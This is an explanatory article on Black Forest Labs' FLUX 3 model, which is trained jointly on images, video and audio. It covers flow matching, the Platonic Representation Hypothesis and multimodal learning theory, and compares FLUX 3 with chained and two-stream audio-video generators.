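# FLUX 3 and the case for one flow model of images, video and audio

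## What Black Forest Labs announced, and how flow models work

FLUX 3 is an AI model that generates images, video and sound, and serves as a starting point for robot controllers. The German company Black Forest Labs (BFL), previously known for image generators, announced it on 23 July 2026. BFL trained one network on images, video and audio together instead of putting a common interface in front of separate models. BFL claims in *FLUX 3* that such a network can be the shared foundation for software that makes media and machines that act in the physical world, because pictures, clips and sounds are partial records of the same reality.

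The announcement makes three claims that could each be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence. BFL says that joint training, which means training one network on several kinds of data, beats training on each kind alone. It also says that Self-Flow, a training method it published in March 2026, beats the standard method, and that FLUX 3 is a better product than most of its rivals. BFL also greatly increased the computing power and data behind FLUX 3, which alone might account for a good product. The announcement's only chart on training compares Self-Flow with the standard method, so it is evidence for Self-Flow but cannot show whether learning from sound improved the pictures.

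### The company and its earlier models

Three of BFL's founders, Robin Rombach, Andreas Blattmann and Patrick Esser, earlier helped create the image-generation techniques VQGAN and latent diffusion, as well as the image generator Stable Diffusion, according to VentureBeat's *Black Forest Labs launches FLUX 3*. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it little by little. Latent diffusion does this on a much smaller, compressed version of the image instead of on the pixels. This reduced the computing power needed enough for Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download from 2022, to run on home computers.

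BFL launched publicly in August 2024 with an image model, FLUX.1, and $31 million in seed money, as Move the Needle's *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026) recounts. Video was already on its roadmap. *Out of the Black Forest*, a report on the DeepLearning.AI site, lists three versions of FLUX.1: a closed one for paying customers and two with open weights, one of them for noncommercial use only. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training, and "open" means that anyone can download them. Each open version had 12 billion parameters.

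FLUX.2, also an image model, followed in November 2025, with an open version of 32 billion parameters. Holguin (2025), in *Black Forest Labs releases Flux 2 image models with open weights*, describes its main parts: a language model from the French company Mistral that can also read images, a network that generates images, and a component that compresses and restores them. By October 2026, BFL had a team of 100 in Freiburg and San Francisco and had raised more than $450 million. Its December 2025 funding round valued it at $3.25 billion.

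FLUX.1 and FLUX.2 already used flow matching, the standard method that BFL compares Self-Flow against. FLUX 3 differs from them in the range of data that one network learns from, the scale of the training, and the use of Self-Flow.

### From pixels and sound waves to tokens

A modality is a kind of data, such as images, video, audio, text or a robot's movements. In raw form the modalities have little in common, and some are enormous. A 20-second clip at 1,280 by 720 pixels and 24 frames a second contains about 1.3 billion colour values, far too many for a large network to process directly.

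An autoencoder makes the data manageable by compressing it. One network, the encoder, turns the data into a short numerical code, and another, the decoder, restores an approximation of the original. Both are trained to bring the restored version closer to the original, so the code keeps what reconstruction needs and drops much of the rest. Researchers call the space of these codes the latent space. The generator works entirely in this space, and the decoder then turns the result into pixels or sound. Detail that the autoencoder cannot restore will be missing from the output, however good the generator is.

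The code reaches the generator as a sequence of tokens. *Self-Supervised Flow Matching for Scalable Multi-Modal Synthesis* (Chefer, Esser and colleagues, 2026), the paper in which BFL researchers introduced Self-Flow, writes the data as N tokens, each a list of C numbers. A token may represent an image patch, a piece of video or a slice of sound. The modalities need very different numbers of tokens. In a 720p video with sound, audio makes up less than 0.5% of the tokens, according to *FLUX 3 x mimic* (2026), Black Forest Labs' companion post to the announcement.

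The tokens are processed by a transformer, the same general design that chatbots use. Each of its many layers revises every token's numbers using a mechanism called attention, which computes how much each token should contribute to each of the others. When picture and sound are in the same sequence, a patch that shows a drumstick hitting a drum can draw on the slice of sound from that moment. A backbone is a large network of this kind that developers adapt for several applications by attaching smaller networks to it or training it further.

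The middle layers of the transformer hold intermediate descriptions of the input, called representations. These form during training without anyone designing them by hand, and they can be more or less useful for other purposes. For a robot, a good representation lets a small added network easily extract the gripper's position or the direction in which a part is sliding.

Black Forest Labs separates this from the quality of the world model, which predicts how a scene will change, including in response to actions. A network might predict scenes very well but encode the relevant facts in too tangled a form for a small controller to extract them.

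### Flow matching, step by step

Flow matching trains a network to turn noise into data. Let x₀ be a piece of clean data, already compressed into tokens, and let x₁ be random noise of the same size, with each number drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. For any time t between 0 and 1, mix the two:

xₜ = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁

At t = 0 the mixture is clean data, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. In between, xₜ travels along a straight line from data to noise. Its velocity, the rate at which it changes as t grows, is the same all the way:

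dxₜ/dt = x₁ − x₀

The network f receives the mixture xₜ and the time t, without being told which data and which noise went in, and has to predict the velocity. Training reduces the average squared error of that prediction:

L = E ‖f(xₜ, t) − (x₁ − x₀)‖²

Here E is the average over pieces of data, samples of noise and values of t.

For example, if the data is a single number, 2, and the noise is −1, then at t = 0.5 the network receives 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5. The target velocity is −1 − 2 = −3. If the network predicts −2.5, the squared error is 0.25, and training adjusts the weights slightly to bring predictions in similar cases closer to −3. A real clip has many numbers, and the same calculation applies to each.

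To generate a sample, the computer draws fresh noise, sets t = 1, uses the network to predict a velocity, moves the sample a short distance in the opposite direction, and repeats until t = 0. A step of size Δ takes the sample from xₜ to xₜ − Δ·f(xₜ, t). This approximately solves the equation dxₜ/dt = f(xₜ, t) backwards, from noise to data. In the example, one step of 0.5 from the value 0.5, with the correct velocity of −3, gives 0.5 − 0.5·(−3) = 2, the data value.

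One step is enough there only because the example has a single possible answer. Suppose instead that the data contain 2 and −2 in equal numbers. An input of 0.5 at t = 0.5 could then come from 2 mixed with noise of −1, where the velocity is −3, or from −2 mixed with noise of 3, where the velocity is 5. The prediction that minimizes squared error is the average of these velocities, weighted by how likely each is. Noise of −1 is about 55 times as likely as noise of 3, so the network's best prediction is roughly −2.86, close to the velocity in the more likely case.

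At t = 1 the network's prediction is much less accurate, because its input is pure noise. For a noise value of −1 the best prediction is −1, and a single full-length step would land on 0, halfway between the two data values. With pictures, the equivalent result is a blurry average of many images. Small steps avoid this because each one makes the sample a little less noisy and the next prediction a little more definite. But each step adds computing time. In the timings in Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), the base version of a small image model takes 50 steps, and a version that BFL trained to work in fewer takes 16.

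A text prompt enters as an additional input to the network. The predicted velocities then lead towards data that fit the words.

Nothing in these formulas depends on the modality. *Video-Action Models for Data-Efficient Industrial Manipulation* (Chisari, Charalambous and colleagues, 2026) uses them for both video and robot movements. The team, from the robotics company Mimic Robotics and the carmaker BMW, built a robot controller called FLUX-mimic on top of FLUX 3. For video, x₀ is a compressed clip, and for the robot it is a short sequence of movements. The only other difference is that the team draws the training time t from a separate distribution for each, and both distributions favour noisier inputs.

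This generality makes it possible to train one flow model on several modalities, but it gives no reason to expect that learning one will help with another. Self-Flow keeps the velocity objective and adds a second training task meant to improve the model's representation.

Technical papers differ on which way time runs, so readers may need to check each paper's convention. *Flex-π* (2026), a paper on a different robot controller, puts noise at time 0 and data at time 1, which reverses the sign of the velocity.

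### What goes in and what comes out

FLUX 3 accepts text, images, video and audio, and generates images or video with sound. It can generate up to 20 seconds of video in a single run, producing the sound and pictures together. Longer sequences need additional software to chain clips.

Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Video, Part 1* (2026) describes the first public version, which generates video at 720p and then enlarges it to 1080p. A user can start from text alone, or supply a first frame, a last frame or several frames in between, and the model fills in the motion. It can also continue an existing clip from up to four seconds of video and sound. BFL lists 13 languages that characters can speak.

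Robot control is the less familiar output. *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) defines action prediction as predicting an agent's next action and the resulting state of its surroundings from a series of observations, such as the views of several cameras on a robot's workstation. Black Forest Labs has trained FLUX 3 itself to output actions, and has also used the pretrained video network as the base for specialised controllers such as FLUX-mimic.

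BFL's documents differ on whether the original training mix included actions. The press release, *Black Forest Labs Unveils FLUX 3* (2026), lists action prediction among the jointly trained modalities, while the announcement on the company's site names only images, video and audio. In the companion post, BFL describes adding actions during a large training run and then observing the effect on video quality. Actions were probably added later, since the companion post is the most detailed of the three accounts.

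Black Forest Labs (BFL) groups all this under the term "visual intelligence". In July it defined the term as models that "perceive, predict, and act across physical and digital environments". For the network, perceiving would mean forming a usable representation of a scene, predicting would mean generating what comes next, and acting would mean sending commands to a robot or a computer. By September the company had expanded its description to include understanding and reasoning, with image editing and the simulation of environments among the examples. Neither version includes a way to measure visual intelligence, so researchers can test only particular abilities that fall under it.

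So far, FLUX 3 uses written language only as input. BFL says one goal for its next generation of models is to predict language in the same network as perception and action.

### Releases up to December 2026

BFL brought the parts of FLUX 3 out one at a time:

- 23 July: BFL announces FLUX 3 and opens early access, by application, to the video model; Mimic Robotics is among the first partners for robot control.
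- 4 August: FLUX 3 Video becomes generally available through BFL's programming interface and selected partners.
- 22 September: BFL publishes FLUX 3 Action, a robot-control model of 7 billion parameters derived from the FLUX 3 backbone, with open weights.
- 1 October: FLUX 3 Image, the full model for generating and editing images, comes out.
- 15 October: FLUX 3 Image Klein follows, a smaller image model of 5.6 billion parameters with open weights.
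- 3 December: Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026) presents a faster successor to the October image model, which makes a one-megapixel picture in about three seconds.

FLUX 3 Dev, which was part of the July plan, is missing. BFL had promised open weights for a multimodal backbone that would cover video, audio, images and action prediction together. VentureBeat noted at the time that this went well beyond earlier "Dev" releases, which handled only images, and that BFL had given no licence terms, parameter count or hardware requirements. BFL said then that open-weight versions would arrive later in the year.

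By early December, no model called FLUX 3 Dev had appeared. The two open releases deliver parts of what was promised. Klein makes and edits images and FLUX 3 Action controls robots, but neither gives outside researchers the full backbone.

With that backbone, they could examine its representations and run their own tests on all its modalities. But they could not tell from the weights alone whether joint training helped. To find out, someone would have to train a second model without, say, the audio or the still images, and compare the two.

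BFL also promised more technical details, but by early December it had published no technical report on FLUX 3. The public information is spread across several documents. The Self-Flow paper explains the training method, but most of its experiments use models of about 625 million parameters, less than a tenth of the size of FLUX 3 Action. A BFL diagram, reproduced in The Decoder's *Flux 3 generates videos with native audio up to 20 seconds long*, shows one transformer with dedicated encoders and decoders for images, video, audio and actions. In the companion post, BFL says that video prediction accounts for over 95% of the total compute used in training. It also says that the training video includes tens of millions of hours of general material, plus hundreds of thousands of hours of people and robots handling objects.

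Chisari and colleagues, who are outside BFL, give the fullest account of the pretraining. They confirm that BFL used Self-Flow and trained FLUX 3 jointly on images, video and audio. They put the amount of general video at "millions of hours", which is less precise than BFL's own figure. They also disclose that the pretraining included all their industrial recordings, 295.8 hours across 31 tasks, including the tasks on which they later tested the robots.

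BFL's announcement and companion post omit the size of the full model, the names of its autoencoders, and the number of images and amount of separate audio used in training. Without those numbers, an outsider cannot judge how much of FLUX 3's quality comes from mixing modalities and how much from the volume of video.

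## The argument that images, video and audio record one reality

BFL expects the modalities to help each other because they have a common source. A photograph, a clip and a sound recording of a cup hitting the floor have different formats, but the same event caused all three. From this, Black Forest Labs builds an argument in three steps:

1. Each modality is a projection of one underlying reality, and every sensor loses some of the information.
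2. The projections constrain one another. The sound has to match the impact, the motion has to fit the mass, and the future has to follow from the past.
3. A model that learns the projections together must therefore represent what produced them.

According to BFL, each modality contributes different information. Images record the layout of a scene at one moment. Video adds time, and so captures motion and the regularities of physics. Audio carries traces of mechanical causes that a camera cannot pick up. For example, a full barrel and an empty one may look identical but sound different when someone knocks on them. Language connects all this to goals, abstractions and instructions.

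The first premise fits raw recordings better than published media. Studios add much of a film's sound after shooting, and a cartoon records no physical event. BFL advertises animation and cinematic footage among FLUX 3's styles, so the training data presumably contain both. Sound and picture still match in this material, but partly by convention. A punch in a film, for example, sounds the way audiences expect. A model trained on such material learns these conventions along with the physics.

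### The gains BFL claims

BFL's documents derive five main gains from this argument:

- Sound fits events, so that speech follows the lips and an impact is heard when it happens.
- Motion fits mass, because a model that gets weight or contact wrong produces video that looks wrong.
- Audio costs little extra, since video takes up nearly all of the training compute and nearly all of a clip's tokens.
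- Robot actions are one more view of a reality the model already covers, so adding them should do no lasting harm to video quality.
- Still images improve, because video contributes physical dynamics and audio contributes information about events.

In its companion post on robotics, Black Forest Labs calls audio "the easy modality" because a model that has learned video needs little more to learn how picture and sound are linked. Its claim about still images, made when it released the small image model Klein, depends on the opposite effect, with audio and video helping the model learn images. Evidence that video helps with audio therefore doesn't support the claim about still images, nor does evidence for that claim show that video helps with audio.

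Audio makes up less than 0.5% of the tokens, which is why it adds little compute. But if training averages the error over all tokens equally, audio also accounts for less than 0.5% of the objective and could have little influence on the shared weights. BFL may give audio tokens extra weight to offset this. A few audio tokens can also carry a lot of information, as the sound of a single knock on the barrel does.

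The claim about actions is more modest than the others. BFL predicted that adding actions would cause a brief disturbance followed by full recovery, and reports seeing that in a large training run. Recovery means that the new modality did no lasting damage, but not that learning actions made the videos better.

### Coherence does not require shared weights

A toy world shows how much of this follows from the premises. The only events in it are hammer blows on blocks. Half the blocks are wood and always thud when struck, and the other half are metal and always clang.

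A video generator and an audio generator that are trained separately can each be perfect at their own task and still produce mismatched clips when combined. Suppose the video generator shows wood half the time and metal the other half, and the audio generator produces a thud half the time and a clang the other half. If they run independently, all four combinations are equally common, so half the clips pair wood with a clang or metal with a thud.

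Now let the audio generator see the finished video. It produces a thud for wood and a clang for metal, and no clip is mismatched. The general rule comes from probability theory. For a video v and a soundtrack a,

p(v, a) = p(v) · p(a | v)

The probability of a video and soundtrack pair, p(v, a), equals the probability of the video, p(v), times the probability of the soundtrack given that video, p(a | v). A video generator that matches p(v), followed by an audio generator that matches p(a | v), therefore reproduces the distribution of pairs exactly. Coherence requires one output to depend on the other, but the two networks don't need to share any weights. Real networks only approximate these probabilities, and a joint model may approximate them better, but that is a matter of engineering and does not follow from the modalities having one source.

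A further claim is that sharing improves each modality. Suppose all the blocks are painted grey, so that wood and metal look the same, and the hammer rebounds higher from metal. A network that trains on silent video has to infer from the rebounds alone that there are two kinds of block. A network that also trains on the sound of the blows can sort the clips by material and may learn both rebounds from fewer examples. Learning from sound would then improve the silent videos it generates. Machine-learning researchers call this positive transfer.

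Adding sound doesn't always help. With enough clips, the silent network would learn to tell the two kinds of rebound apart anyway, while the network with sound has to use part of its capacity for thuds and clangs, so transfer can be negative. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (2026) describes the effect of other modalities on a model's usable capacity with a coefficient that can be positive or negative, and *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) reports that simple tasks help across modalities while complex ones compete.

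### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

BFL's picture of sensors and projections closely resembles an earlier one in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposed that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of real things. In the paper's diagram, images and text are projections of one world, and larger models with more varied training recover more of it.

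"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons for convergence. First, fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. Second, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if one exists. Third, deep networks tend towards simple solutions, which makes large networks less likely to arrive at needlessly different ones.

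They also prove convergence for an idealised world of separate events. The proof concerns contrastive learners, networks that learn to tell observations that occur close together in time from observations drawn at random. Such a network ends up scoring the similarity of two observations a and b, up to a constant, as

K(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ]

Here P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together, and P(a) · P(b) is what that probability would be if they were unrelated. If two events occur close together four times as often as they would by chance, their similarity is log 4. Assume that every event has exactly one picture and one sentence of its own. The pictures and the sentences then occur close together as often as the events do, so a network trained only on the pictures and a network trained only on the sentences learn the same similarities.

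The proof depends on that one-to-one assumption, which contradicts BFL's first premise. The assumption fails for grey blocks, because a wooden one and a metal one produce the same picture. Even if it held, it would not help BFL much. If each modality lost no information, each would be enough on its own given sufficient data, and joint training could at most reach the same point sooner. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the main advantage of data linking modalities might then be efficiency. For lossy data, they suggest a weaker claim, that the information two modalities share limits how far their representations can agree.

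"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" draws an implication close to BFL's claim. If a common representation exists, the best vision model should learn from sentences as well as images, and some number of words should be as useful for training it as a given number of pixels.

Their evidence came from networks trained separately on images and on text. They took pairs of pictures and captions from Wikipedia. For each pair, they used a vision model to find the ten pairs with the most similar pictures and a language model to find the ten with the most similar captions. The score was the share of pairs on both lists. More capable language models scored higher, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1, or fewer than two shared pairs in ten. They left open whether this was strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement.

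*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to think the original evidence was weak. The original test used 1,024 pairs of images and captions. In a collection that small, two models may choose the same nearest neighbour for a car because there is no other car to choose. With millions of pairs, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make. Agreement between one vision model and one language model was 0.135 on the original collection and 0.008 on a collection of 15 million pairs. Agreement between two models of the same modality stayed stable as the collection grew. The paper concludes that images and text share broad categories but arrange the detail within them differently.

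The overlap of 0.008 is still far above chance, so the two kinds of model have something in common. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) tried to separate real similarity from artefacts of measurement. Wide networks can look alike by chance on some measures. Deep networks offer more pairs of layers to compare, so the best match among them is higher even when the networks are unrelated. The team repeatedly shuffled the pairings between inputs to measure how unrelated representations score, then corrected for this. Most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but the overlap in which items are neighbours remained. Koepke and colleagues reply that in a collection of about a thousand items, even this overlap reflects only coarse categories.

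Some of the similarity between networks may come from their architecture rather than from learning about the world. In a comparison of language models, *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found a similarity of 0.864 between untrained networks, which had only their architecture in common, and 0.612 between trained ones.

Researchers also disagree about whether better language models still agree more closely with vision models. Koepke and colleagues found that they no longer do. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that the trend continues in newer models if the captions are clean and informative. But in their tests, too, agreement across modalities stayed well below agreement within a single modality.

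The difference between coarse and fine structure matters to BFL because a model can match a hammer to a bang using categories alone, but needs detail to match the bang to the right frame and force. The critics' results make it unlikely that such detail would match across separately trained networks without further training. They do not rule out that FLUX 3 learns it, because FLUX 3 trains on clips in which sound and picture are already synchronised. The evidence also comes mostly from still images and text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes the hypothesis as largely unexplored for models that predict the results of actions.

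### When theory favours learning several modalities

Several proofs show that learning from more than one modality can work better than learning from one, but none of them rests on conditions that quite match FLUX 3.

*What Makes Multi-modal Learning Better than Single (Provably)* (Huang, Du and colleagues, 2021) gave an early general result for models that combine several inputs to make one prediction, such as classifying a video from its frames and sound. It showed that a model with more modalities can estimate the underlying representation more accurately and so make fewer errors on new data. The guarantee requires a large sample and a model class that contains the true solution. It also covers an easier case than BFL's, because the model receives the extra modality as input when it makes its prediction, while a generator of still images receives no soundtrack.

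Lu (2023), in *A Theory of Multimodal Learning*, covers the harder case, in which the model trains on two modalities and then has to work with one. Two conditions produce the advantage. One modality must be learnable from the other, which Lu calls connection, and the task must be easier with both than with one, which Lu calls heterogeneity. In Lu's example the modalities are two numbers, x and y, with y = θx for some unknown θ, and the task is to predict

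z = sin(1/y)

Suppose a training example has x = 0.5 and y = 0.1. Then θ = 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and the learner can now predict z from x alone. Without y, the learner knows only the value of sin(2/θ), which is consistent with infinitely many values of θ. More examples would narrow them down, but the problem is far harder. For y to help, it must differ from x, because a copy would add nothing, and it must be related to x, so that one can be inferred from the other. The grey blocks meet both conditions as long as the rebound reveals the material.

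These proofs require matched examples, such as a picture and its sound. *Better Together* (Gupta, Sundaram and colleagues, 2025) drops that requirement and comes closest to BFL's claim that each modality is evidence about one reality. It assumes that each observation is a weighted sum of hidden factors plus noise, and that the modalities share some of those factors. Each modality then adds information about the shared factors, even when the examples are unmatched.

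In the simplest case there is one shared factor, and each observation measures it directly with some error. A hundred pictures with an error variance of 1 give an estimate with a variance of 1/100, or 0.01. A hundred sounds that aren't paired with the pictures, with an error variance of 4, add 100/4 = 25 units of information and reduce the variance to 1/(100 + 25), or 0.008. If pictures contain no information about some factor, a single sound that does will improve the estimate of it more than any number of extra pictures. In practice, the team passed different modalities through the same weights and found better performance on tasks such as classification.

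The linear model leaves out competition for capacity. In that model, using sounds to estimate the shared factor never reduces what the pictures contribute, but a network of fixed size has to divide its weights among everything it learns.

For generative models, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory for Conditional Generative Modeling on Multiple Data Sources*, compare one model trained on K sources with K separate models. They derive an upper limit on the error in each case. The limit for the joint model, divided by the limit for separate models, is

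√(1 − ((K − 1)/K) · β)

where β measures how similar the sources are, from 0 to 1. With three sources and a similarity of 0.5, the ratio is about 0.82, so the joint model's limit is 18% lower. With a similarity of 0 the ratio is 1 and there is no gain.

Nobody has measured β for images, video and audio, and applying the formula to them would be hard to justify. The team's experiments with diffusion models used categories of images as the sources, and those have far more in common than a picture and a sound. The theory also assumes a model expressive enough to fit every source, so the ratio can never exceed 1 and the theory doesn't cover harm from limited capacity.

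*Modality Competition* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) proves that joint training can make a network learn some modalities and neglect the rest when each modality has its own encoder and the encoders' outputs meet only at the end. This helps explain why a network trained on the best single modality sometimes outperforms one trained on several. FLUX 3 is less exposed to this failure. A classifier can ignore the sound if the picture is enough to get the answer, but ignoring sound raises the training error of a model that has to generate it.

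These results make BFL's expectation reasonable but don't establish it. They suggest that transfer is most likely when one modality reveals something the others show poorly and the network has spare capacity. A large video model already has vast numbers of clips to infer weight and contact from, so audio may improve its pictures only a little.

### Could surface regularities be enough?

The most serious objection concerns the third premise. A model might produce matching pictures and sounds without representing what caused them.

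In the unpainted toy world, a network could learn to pair visible grain with a thud and a shiny surface with a clang. It would make no errors on its training data, but it would have learned about textures rather than materials. Given a steel block with a wood-grain print, it would produce a thud. A network can therefore be perfectly coherent on familiar data while having learned little about the cause.

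Philosophers call a version of this the disjunction problem, the problem of telling whether an internal state represents only wood or also anything that looks like wood. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures of correlation between representations cannot settle such questions, and that relying on the Platonic hypothesis risks mistaking spurious correlation for genuine representation. Huh and colleagues accept that specialised systems may rely on shortcuts detached from reality, but they expect training on many tasks to make those shortcuts less useful.

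That expectation is also the best defence of BFL's third premise. Once the training data include printed steel blocks with their clangs, the grain rule fails and the network needs a better one. Each added modality supplies more cases in which a shortcut can fail. More varied data therefore make a representation of the cause more likely, but this is a weaker claim than that the model "must" have one.

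BFL argues that a model can't rely on shortcuts to generate realistic video and has to learn contact, motion, weight, and cause and effect, because any error in them is visible. This is persuasive for gross errors in common situations, such as a hand that passes through a cup, but less so for errors that leave the picture plausible. A ball that falls a fifth too slowly may look fine when nothing in the frame indicates its size or distance. A physical mistake that changes few numbers in the compressed code also adds little to the training error. Dedicated physics tests are needed to measure how often video generators make such mistakes.

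BFL also has a more direct reply. If FLUX 3 represents contact and position internally, a small added network should be able to turn its middle-layer features into robot movements, and BFL reports that FLUX-mimic does this on real robots. The robot has to close its gripper where the part actually is, so success is evidence against the idea that the model has learned only appearances, at least for the facts that the task requires. It is weaker evidence for joint training, since a network trained on video alone might supply the same features.

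## How one network can handle several modalities, and what separate generators do instead

BFL has not published the layer-by-layer design of FLUX 3. The closest public account is the Self-Flow paper by Chefer and colleagues, which describes much smaller research models.

### What the modalities share

The Self-Flow paper uses a separate ready-made autoencoder for each modality. The image autoencoder comes from FLUX.2, the video one from the open video generator Wan2.2, and the audio one from the music generator SongBloom. An image token has 128 numbers, a video token 48 and an audio token 64, while the transformer works with 1,152 numbers per token. Each modality therefore has its own input layer, which expands its tokens to 1,152 numbers, and its own output layer, which reduces them again at the end. The modalities share all the other weights.

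If each separate layer is a single matrix, the three pairs contain 2 × (128 + 48 + 64) × 1,152 weights, or about 553,000 of the network's 625 million. Images, video and audio then share more than 99.9% of the weights. This count excludes the autoencoders, which are three separate networks.

Because the modalities share so many weights, it is hard to replace a part used by only one of them. A better audio autoencoder would produce a different code, which the audio layers would have to learn from scratch, and adjusting the shared weights to suit those layers could make image and video generation worse. Adding a modality is simpler. For an experiment with robots, the team removed the audio layers, added new ones for actions and continued training.

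### Mixed training and joint generation

Each training step uses one modality, chosen at random with a probability of 57% for images, 30% for video and 13% for audio. The program assembles a batch, the group of examples used for one update of the network's weights, from 38 images, 8 videos or 16 sound clips. These batch sizes make all steps take about the same time. The batch passes through the autoencoder and input layer for its modality, then the shared transformer, then that modality's own output layer. Finally, the program multiplies the error by a factor chosen for that modality and updates the weights.

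Training on a batch of images doesn't change the audio layers, but it does change the shared weights that the next batch of audio will use. In this setup, images can help or harm audio only through these shared weights.

The team chose the proportions of images, video and audio in the training batches. It had 200 million images, 6 million videos and 1 million ten-second pieces of music. If every example were equally likely to be selected, audio would make up only about 1% of the batches. The team raised that share to 13%, so the network went through the music about 20 times for each pass through the images. The team also tried five sets of error weights, with the audio weight ranging from 0.24 to 0.73. All three modalities share the network's limited capacity, so these settings influence which of them it handles best.

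Chefer and colleagues call this the mixed setting, as distinct from the joint setting, where a model generates two modalities together in one pass. In the notation of the hammer example, mixed training teaches a network p(v) and p(a), each given a text prompt, while joint generation requires p(v, a).

The distinction matters for BFL's argument that sound and picture constrain each other. The mixed model's audio was music unconnected to the videos, and its video captions described only what was visible, so no example paired a cup hitting the floor with the clatter it makes. If the music helped with the videos at all, it did so through more general patterns, such as rhythm, or through words shared by both kinds of caption. The linear model of Gupta and colleagues shows that unmatched data can help in principle, but this kind of experiment cannot test whether a model learns physics from videos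 paired with their own sound.

To teach the network to generate video and audio together, the team trained it further on videos with their soundtracks. The captions described both picture and sound, and the model received the first frame as a starting point. A model from the mixed setting could keep its input and output layers for this stage, but a model trained only on video needed new audio layers with random weights.

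FLUX 3 generates video and sound in one pass, so Black Forest Labs (BFL) must have given it some joint training too. In its companion post, BFL says it trained the model on all three modalities "from the beginning". That could mean batches of one modality each, videos paired with their soundtracks, or a combination.

### A two-second clip, step by step

We can use the paper's compression rates to follow a clip through such a network. Suppose a clip of a cup hitting the floor has 45 frames, each 192 pixels high and 336 wide. At 24 frames a second it lasts just under two seconds, and it contains about 8.7 million colour values.

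1. The video autoencoder divides the height and width by 16, which leaves a grid of 12 by 21. It gives the first frame a time slice of its own and packs each further group of four frames into one, for 1 + 44/4 = 12 slices. The clip becomes 12 × 12 × 21 = 3,024 tokens.
2. The audio autoencoder produces 25 tokens per second, so the soundtrack becomes 48 tokens.
3. The input layers expand each noisy token to 1,152 numbers, and the transformer also receives its position.
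4. In every layer of the transformer, each of the 3,072 tokens can draw on all the others and on the words of the prompt. Leaving the prompt aside, that makes about 9.4 million pairs of tokens. Some 290,000 of them, or 3%, link a piece of picture with a piece of sound. Through these pairs the clatter can come to match the moment of impact.
5. The output layers turn the result into a predicted velocity for every token. After 50 steps, the number in most of the paper's tests, the two decoders restore the frames and the sound.

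Audio accounts for 48 of the 3,072 tokens, or 1.6%. This share shrinks at higher resolutions, because the video takes more tokens while the audio takes the same number. At the same compression rates, a second of 720p video takes 6 × 45 × 80 = 21,600 tokens and a second of audio takes 25, about 0.1% of the total. BFL's figure for FLUX 3, less than 0.5%, is consistent with these rates but also with quite different ones. A 20-second clip would take 432,000 video tokens, a very long sequence for attention to process, so BFL has good reason to compress video more than the research models did.

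### Three other designs

Developers can also combine modalities while sharing far fewer weights. The last row of the table describes one model that reads and writes text and also makes images.

| Design | Weights in common | Where information crosses | Changing one part |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared transformer | Almost all | Both ways in every layer, if both modalities are in the sequence | May require retraining on every modality |
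| Silent video first, then sound | None | Once, from the finished video to the sound | Either model can change alone |
| Two linked streams | Few or none | Both ways, through links between the streams | Requires retraining the links |
| Text and images in one sequence, with separate weights for reading and drawing | Few | From text and finished images to the image in progress | One branch can train while the other stays frozen |

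#### Silent video first, then sound

In a chained system, a video model finishes a silent clip and a second model adds the sound. *Precise Video-to-Audio Generation with Cross-Modal Alignment in Latent Space* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduced Flowley for the second step. Flowley is a flow model, but it generates only audio.

Flowley samples eight frames from each second of video. CLIP, an image encoder trained to match pictures with captions, turns each frame into a single list of numbers, and Flowley's audio tokens attend to these lists and to a text description. The sound model therefore gets eight summaries of the picture per second, while the shared network had about 1,600 video tokens per second in the clip of the falling cup.

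Flowley keeps the sound in sync with the video by limiting which frames an audio token can use. For example, the sound 1.5 seconds into a clip belongs to frame 12. In the setting that Tran and colleagues illustrate, the first of ten layers gives frame 12 full weight, frame 17 half weight and frame 22 none. Each later layer reduces the weight of the neighbouring frames, and the last uses frame 12 alone. Early layers can thus use context, such as a hand letting go of the cup, while late layers determine the timing.

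Because the video is generated first, the sound can be matched to it but not the other way around. In theory that is enough for a coherent clip, as in the toy world, provided the sound model receives all the relevant information. In practice, an impact can fall anywhere in the 0.125 seconds between two sampled frames, and the model has to infer the moment from the frames around it. Speech and dance are harder still, since the video model has to fix the lip movements or the steps before any voice or music exists.

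On the other hand, a developer can switch to a better video model without retraining Flowley, and Flowley can add sound to footage from a real camera. Flowley also avoids a weakness of some older chains, which convert the video to text and then generate sound from the text. A description such as "a cup falls and breaks" specifies the right noise but not when it happens.

Chains of specialised models can also make mistakes that analysing the whole clip at once would prevent. Tran and colleagues rebuilt an earlier captioning system that analysed picture and sound with separate models and then merged the results. Its sound model often confused the rumble of a car engine with a lion's roar.

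#### Two linked streams

Lightricks's LTX-2 uses two transformers, one with 14 billion parameters for video and one with 5 billion for audio, which process the same clip simultaneously. Cross-attention lets the tokens in each stream draw on those in the other, so a voice can influence lip movements and vice versa. In October 2026, Releasebot's *diffusers Updates & Release Notes* (2026) listed new software for a later version, LTX-2.5.

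Ovi, by researchers at Character.AI and Yale University, follows the same plan with two transformers that have the same design. The researchers began with an existing video model and trained the audio transformer separately, on hundreds of thousands of hours of sound. They then linked the two and trained them together on video with sound.

This design lets developers give each modality as much capacity as it needs, and adding sound doesn't reduce the weights available for pictures. But the model has more parameters in total. A computer running LTX-2 has to hold 19 billion, although each token uses only the ones in its own stream. In a shared network, every audio token passes through the full-size transformer, but there are so few audio tokens that this adds little work.

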